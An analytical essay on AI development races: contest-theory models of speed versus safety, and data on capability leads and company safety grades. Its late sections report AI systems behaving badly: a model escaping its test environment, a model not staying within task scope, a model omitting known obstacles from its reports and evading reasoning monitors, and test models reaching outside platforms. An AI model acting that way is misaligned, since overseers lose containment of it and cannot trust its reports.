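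*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an earlier model in which each team's score equals its capability minus its safety effort. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part in who wins. Safety effort ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the chance that the team avoids a disaster if it wins.

Capability matters more when it varies more widely. If it ranges only from 0 to 0.1, a team with no capability can overtake the most capable one by cutting its safety effort by slightly more than 0.1. Corner-cutting then decides the winner, as long as some teams do it and others don't. If capability ranges from 0 to 5, a team that drops all precautions can make up a gap of at most 1.

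But every team faces the same temptation, so in equilibrium they all take fewer precautions and the most capable team still wins. The next table shows the chance of a disaster with two teams, assuming that each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster and that every capability within the range is equally likely.

| Capability ranges from 0 to | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
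|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The more capable team wins in all nine cases, yet the chance of a disaster ranges from zero to 83%, so selecting the most capable developer does not ensure a safe result. When teams know only their own capability, selecting the more capable team also favors safety, because that team takes more precautions. With capability ranging from 0 to 1, a team at 0.8 chooses a safety effort of 0.4 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2.

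Narrowing the range of capability makes skill matter less relative to haste, whereas adding luck makes a race less decisive by making both matter less. Suppose that capability ranges from 0 to 1, nobody knows anyone's capability, and each team's score also includes a random amount between 0 and 1. This luck makes near-ties less likely, so a small cut in safety changes the result less often. Safety effort rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of a disaster falls from 50% to 25%. The more capable team wins 75% of the time instead of always.

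For the two colleagues who did not know which of them was abler, reducing the role of luck raised both effort and the abler one's chance of promotion, so an employer who wanted effort faced no trade-off. A planner who fears haste does face a trade-off when neither team knows which is abler, because in a more decisive race the abler team wins more often but both teams are less safe.

### Equal laboratories and the speed of the race

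Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how decisiveness affects speed. In the model, three laboratories go through a takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. More research brings an earlier arrival but leaves less time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

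The laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by a fixed factor, which depends on what Gan calls contest sensitivity. In the main version, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The last column of the next table applies the same formula to a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

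| Contest | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Laboratory a year ahead wins the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as decisive | 14.6 months | 81% | 75% |
| Main version | 18 months | 75% | 55% |
| Half as decisive | 29.4 months | 49% | 44% |
| Head start has no effect | 55 months | 12% | 33% |

A common rule that set the same research share for every laboratory, chosen in their joint interest, would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. Without the rule, the laboratories move faster than this even when a head start has no effect on the prize, because each still takes into account only a third of the danger it creates.

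Immediate sharing of all capability findings removes both causes of the faster race. All three laboratories then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and each bears all the danger its research adds. They slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan notes that real sharing would be less complete, since laboratories can gain a head start by delaying publication and can keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use what they published.

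Gan's laboratories all have the same computing power, technology and stake in the outcome, and in equilibrium each wins the prize a third of the time, whatever the contest sensitivity. The model therefore cannot show how contest sensitivity affects the selection of the strongest laboratory. The one-year lead in the table is an assumption, and the odds are for the commercial prize, which a laboratory can win without arriving first. The speeds are also illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the contest sensitivity so that the laboratories would put half of their computing power into research.

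Gan does consider laboratories that behave differently from one another. If one of the three limits its research to 10% of its computing power, the other two still choose 46%. By Gan's formulas, the restrained laboratory arrives almost ten months after them and wins the prize about 19% of the time. If the contest were half as decisive and all three kept the same shares, its chance of winning would rise to 26%. But in that contest, three equal laboratories would choose only about 8%. If the two unrestrained laboratories chose 8%, the restrained one would no longer be behind, and its chance would be about a third.

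### A careful developer and a reckless one

An invented example separates the effects that these models combine. Suppose a careful developer competes with a reckless one. Each has a score for how fast it progresses, and the careful one's odds of arriving first are the ratio of its score to the reckless one's, raised to the power r, as in Tullock's formula. The reckless developer has a skill of 1 and adds 0.3 by rushing, so it scores 1.3. The careful one's score is just its skill. We first hold their behaviour fixed.

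| Careful developer's score | Careful one wins, r = 4 | Careful one wins, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 48% |

If the careful developer scores 1.5, it is ahead despite its caution, and a less decisive race reduces its advantage. If it scores 1.2, it is more skilled than its rival but behind because the rival rushes, and a less decisive race helps it. With behaviour fixed, making the race less decisive moves both developers' chances of winning towards one half. This helps the careful developer only when it is behind, and even then never raises its chance above one half.

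A planner who wants to make the race less decisive for the sake of caution would need to know who is ahead. The effect also depends on which advantage becomes less important. Requiring the same tests from everyone, for example, could make rushing useless without making the race depend more on luck. The reckless developer's score would then fall to 1, and at r = 4 the careful developer would win 84% of the time with a score of 1.5 and 67% with a score of 1.2.

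### How the two developers respond

Now suppose the reckless developer can choose whether to rush, and that rushing does it some harm, such as its own share of the danger, equal to a tenth of the value of winning. It will then rush only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. Depending on the careful developer's score, rushing adds 20 or 25 points at r = 4 but only 6 or 7 at r = 1, so the reckless developer rushes only in the decisive race.

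| Careful developer's score | r = 4, rival rushes | r = 1, rival still rushes | r = 1, rival stops rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| 1.2 | 42% | 48% | 55% |

When the careful developer has the higher score, lower decisiveness still reduces its chance of winning, but by 4 percentage points instead of 10. When it has the lower score, lower decisiveness now makes it the favourite. If rushing cost the reckless developer only a twentieth of the value of winning, it would rush in both races and the middle column would apply.

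The change in behaviour can matter more than the change in who wins. Suppose a disaster follows 20% of the time if the winner rushed and 5% of the time if it didn't. With the careful developer at 1.5, the overall chance of a disaster is 10% at r = 4. At r = 1, it rises to 12% if the rival keeps rushing but falls to 5% if the rival stops. A planner might accept a less able winner in exchange for the lower risk.

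The careful developer may also rush, which would raise its score from 1.2 to 1.5. Its chance of winning would rise from 42% to 64% at r = 4, but only from 48% to 54% at r = 1. If it would give up its caution for a gain of 15 percentage points or more, it rushes at r = 4 but not at r = 1. At r = 4, the careful developer, which is also the more skilled one, then wins 64% of the time, but because both have rushed, a disaster follows 20% of the time whoever wins. Someone who looked only at who arrived first would think the race selected well, although it no longer selected for caution.

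Models with several equilibria give less definite results. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms with identical payoffs that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. In one example, each firm's market share depends on its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh work out, both firms stop at the same point if a lead has only a moderate effect on the shares. If the effect is strong, one firm stops early, and the other, now well ahead, stops sooner than it would have if the two had stayed level, much as Anna eased off when Ben lost heart. A decisive contest can therefore leave one firm ahead even when both have identical payoffs.

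Fudenberg and Koh also consider a reckless firm that never stops. If its rival stops, the reckless firm is certain to end up ahead, even if the contest is made less decisive. Fear of such a rival can also keep a careful firm racing. In their numerical example, both firms might race until disaster if each thought there was less than about a 5% chance that its rival was willing to stop, even if each would learn almost at once that the other had stopped.

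Careful developers may also keep up with reckless ones by taking the same risks. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them once it passes an unknown threshold. They may value winning differently, but in equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity. The most reckless player alone determines which levels can be equilibria. Because all the players behave alike, changing who wins would not by itself make the winner more careful.

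Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about the influence of a careful firm. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, by contrast, the rivals slow only part of the way, and with a smaller prize they might speed up in response to slight restraint. These responses affect the careful firm's chance of winning as well as the danger. If its rivals barely slow down, the main effect of restraint is that the firm loses its lead.

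### Weaker developers who enter

Lower decisiveness also gives weaker developers a reason to stay in the race or enter it. In the example with scores of 1.5 and 1.3, suppose a third developer with a score of 0.8 could enter at a cost of a tenth of the value of winning. Each developer's chance of winning would then be its score raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all three scores raised to the power r.

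The third developer stays out of the decisive race (r = 4), where it would win only 5% of the time, but enters the less decisive one (r = 1), where it would win 22% of the time. Its entry lowers the careful developer's chance of winning the less decisive race from 54% to 42%, compared with 64% in the decisive race.

More such developers may enter. At r = 1, a sixth newcomer with a score of 0.8 would still win 10.5% of the time, just enough to cover the cost of entry, but a seventh would not win often enough. With six newcomers, the careful developer wins only 20% of the time, and the newcomers together win 63% of the time. Entry can therefore reduce selection far more than the extra luck does in a race between two developers.

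A decisive race, with a high r, may deter a careful weak developer but not a reckless one. If the developer with a score of 0.8 could add 0.3 by rushing, and did not mind the danger, it would win 16% of the time at r = 4 and would enter. This resembles the contests in which weak employees turned to long shots once routine work gave them too little chance of promotion.

The models differ on whether more developers make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms put more of it into speed and less into safety. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan gives every added laboratory as much computing power as the others, so these figures may overstate the risk that a weak newcomer would add.

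In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Suppose each team considers a rival's success half as good as its own. If capability ranges from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of a disaster from 56% to 72%. If it ranges from 0 to 4, the chance falls slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only teams of low capability take risks and the best of five is less likely to be one of them. All teams draw their capability from the same range, so the additional ones are not weaker on average. Polborn finds that additional players reduce recklessness, which contradicts his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. The two models differ in what creates the danger. In the earlier one, the players share a single unknown threshold, while in the later one each firm gives up safety for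 speed.

None of these models combines weaker entrants with a change in decisiveness, so the invented example can only suggest what would happen. Its result also depends on how careful the entrant is. If the third developer is as careful as the first, its entry raises the chance that a careful developer wins from 54% to 64% at r = 1, but only from 64% to 66% at r = 4. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can improve the outcome in some conditions. They attribute this to a change in how the private firms behave, but in a less decisive race such a developer would also have a better chance of arriving first itself, even with fewer resources than the leaders.

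## The record of AI developers: ability, caution and the lead

In the hypothetical race between a careful and a reckless developer, making the race less decisive could help or hurt the careful one, depending on who was ahead and how much rushing could change the result. Public data on AI companies give some idea how decisive the real race is and whether the leading companies are also the more careful ones.

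### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to hold the top spot between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

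The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the top model for all but 23 days of the twelve months from 10 June 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for those 23 days. OpenAI's lead was small, however. In June 2026 its best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. The top score had been rising by about 0.3 points a week, so OpenAI was roughly a week ahead.

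Short stays at the top may reflect chance, or a race in which small advantages matter a lot. Suppose one developer beats another 55% of the time. Under Tullock's formula, its score could be 22% higher than its rival's in a lottery contest (r = 1) or 5% higher in a much more decisive race (r = 4). The record of wins would look the same, but the temptation to hurry would be much stronger at r = 4, where raising its score by 10% would increase the favourite's chance of winning to 64%, compared with 57% at r = 1.

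Release dates can also make the lead change, even when luck plays no part. Suppose two companies progress at the same steady rate, and each releases a model every 14 weeks, midway between the other's releases. The newer model is always better, so the lead changes every seven weeks. Even a company three weeks behind in its research would take the lead with each release, because its new model would contain four weeks' more progress than its rival's seven-week-old one.

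### How far behind the others are

The same countries and companies lead too consistently for chance alone to explain it. Epoch AI finds that every top-scoring model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If a third of the serious contenders were Chinese and each new leader were drawn at random, the probability that all 17 leaders since February 2024 would be American is about 1 in 1,000. These odds are rough because a company's successive models are not independent draws.

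Open models, which anyone can download and run, also lag behind the best models. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open model was four months behind the best model of any kind. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up once its score is no longer significantly worse. If it has to score higher than the model it is catching up to, the lag is six months.

The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests that their developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Companies also do not release some of their best models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

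Followers can partly close the gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a better one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes new defences against rivals who try to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for distillation. In OpenAI's own tests, the attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against its successor. If such defences work outside the laboratory, followers may fall further behind, and the lead may change less often even if luck matters as much as before.

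### Computing power and know-how

A more direct test of decisiveness is how reliably greater resources produce a better model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning to its training compute (the computing power used to train it), its release period and its developer.

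They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025. This explains why the frontier rose over two years, but it does much less to explain why one of several well-funded companies is ahead of the others.

The paper also reports that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the two models, which seems too high. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Growth on that scale would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27, eight times Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's later Grok 4. If the paper overestimates GPT-4.5's compute, it also overestimates compute's share of the result.

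Among rivals at a given time, more compute does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart in the summer of 2025. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute, but scored 147.1 to GPT-5's 150.0.

Mertens and colleagues find large differences in efficiency even between models from the same company. After allowing for release period, a developer's model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient at turning compute into performance as one at the 10th. This variation is the closest measure of luck in the data, although it also includes deliberate choices, such as specialising a model for certain tasks.

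The spread in efficiency allows a rough estimate of r. Suppose that two equally skilled companies release one model each, and that efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same spread as in these data. A company with twice its rival's compute would then have the better model 63% of the time, and a company with ten times as much would have it 87% of the time. Both figures correspond to r of about 0.8, which is less decisive than a lottery contest.

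But companies test their methods on small models before they train a large one, so their flagship models probably vary less. If the spread were fourfold instead of 41-fold, the company with twice the compute would win 82% of the time, which corresponds to an r of just over 2. That is high enough for the two-person contest to have the same outcome as an all-pay auction. The data are therefore consistent with both a race that is mostly luck and one that is almost fully decisive.

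Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. They find that this know-how matters more for building small, cheap models than for building frontier models. A race to the frontier would then favour the company with the most chips, which need not be the one that uses them best. But their data end before most of today's reasoning models and leave out the compute that a model uses while answering.

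### Capability and safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices. The next table compares its July 2026 ranking with each company's best score on Epoch's index up to June. It leaves out Mistral, which ranked last for safety, because Epoch lists the company's August 2025 Medium model without a score.

| Company | Best capability score | Capability rank | Safety rank |
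|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI | 148.9 | 8 | 7 |

The rankings differ only in the order of three neighbouring pairs, and within each pair the capability scores are less than a point apart. Two random rankings of eight companies would agree this closely about one time in 900.

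The agreement is weak evidence about the contest at the very front. OpenAI and Anthropic are practically tied on capability, and their safety scores are not far apart, at 2.28 and 2.66 out of 4 according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The table shows that companies well behind the frontier get worse grades, but not that the more careful of two close rivals tends to win.

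The grades also measure caution only as it appears in public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts used these sources to assess 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. As eWeek points out, the scores do not certify how safely a company's models perform. A careful developer would do badly if it published nothing, and excellent published policies might earn a developer a good grade even if it ignored them.

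According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. All four are in the bottom half of the safety ranking, and not responding may explain part of their low grades. It doesn't explain the whole ranking, because the other five companies rank in nearly the same order for safety as for capability.

Changes since the previous edition follow the same pattern. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the institute had graded eight companies. Between that edition and the July one, xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Its best model was three points below the top in August 2025 and 12 points below in June 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after releasing Muse Spark, which scored 154.6, compared with 130.5 for its Llama 4 Scout a year earlier. But Meta also published a more detailed safety framework, and companies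 often issue such documents when they launch a major model or when a legal deadline approaches. A better grade may therefore reflect newly published documents more than a change in how the company works.

Caution can also lower a company's measured capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a few trusted organisations access to its Mythos model, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Epoch lists an early version of Mythos without a score, so Anthropic may have been further ahead than the index shows.

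### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy makes caution depend on how close the race is. In June, Anthropic's best released model was about a week behind OpenAI's, so Anthropic would not have met the condition for a pause unless it had a much better unreleased model.

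The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These four companies are the most capable in the table and have the best safety grades. The companies below them had fewer pledges to abandon, since most had published no safety framework. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it with anything lasting.

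Companies under pressure can act differently from how they promised. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that it moved resources towards safety.

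OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this training on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security rules caused significant costs and delays, and the new monitoring increased compute by about 20% for the work it covered. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for industry-wide safety standards but acted without waiting for them.

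OpenAI therefore paused even though its recent lead had been small. At the usual rate of progress, a complete stop for those two weeks would have set the company back about 0.6 points, twice its lead over Anthropic in June. The actual loss was probably smaller because other research continued.

In September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Kobie reports in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

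On 17 November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The delay evidently did not stop OpenAI from competing, although this is the company's own comparison on one test. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so withholding an update harmed it less than having nothing to sell would have.

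It is harder to say how much safer the delay made the product. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. It had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported on its work, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

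### Whether the lead makes companies careful

One explanation for the agreement between the rankings is that being ahead makes it easier to be cautious. A company with a secure income can pay for evaluations and extra monitoring, and a short delay is less likely to ruin it. xAI's simultaneous fall in capability and safety fits this explanation, as does Anthropic's policy, which allows for a pause only when the company is well ahead. If this explanation is right, a less decisive race could backfire, because the lead would be less secure and the leader might give up some of its caution.

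The other explanation is that companies lead because they hurry, and that the grades do not reflect this. The July index placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June. That summer's escape exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's containment of its models that the grade had not reflected. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest safety grades, have both reported incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms. These reports are weaker evidence against them than they may appear, because a company that monitored its models less closely would have fewer incidents to report. If haste explains who leads, a less decisive race would reduce the reward for it.

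Money could produce the same agreement even if caution and speed had no effect on each other. A rich company can buy more chips, which raise its capability score, and hire more safety staff, who raise its safety grade. Separating these explanations would require comparing companies with similar resources but different attitudes to risk. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, but they are only one pair, and their order on each ranking could easily change with the next release.

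The companies do not publish the information such a comparison needs most, including how long they test each model, how much they spend on safety, and which releases they delay because a rival is far behind. No one has observed a change in decisiveness while everything else stayed the same. OpenAI's August pause followed a serious incident and came just as its next model approached a dangerous level of cyber capability. Either could have prompted the pause, regardless of how much OpenAI valued a week's lead.
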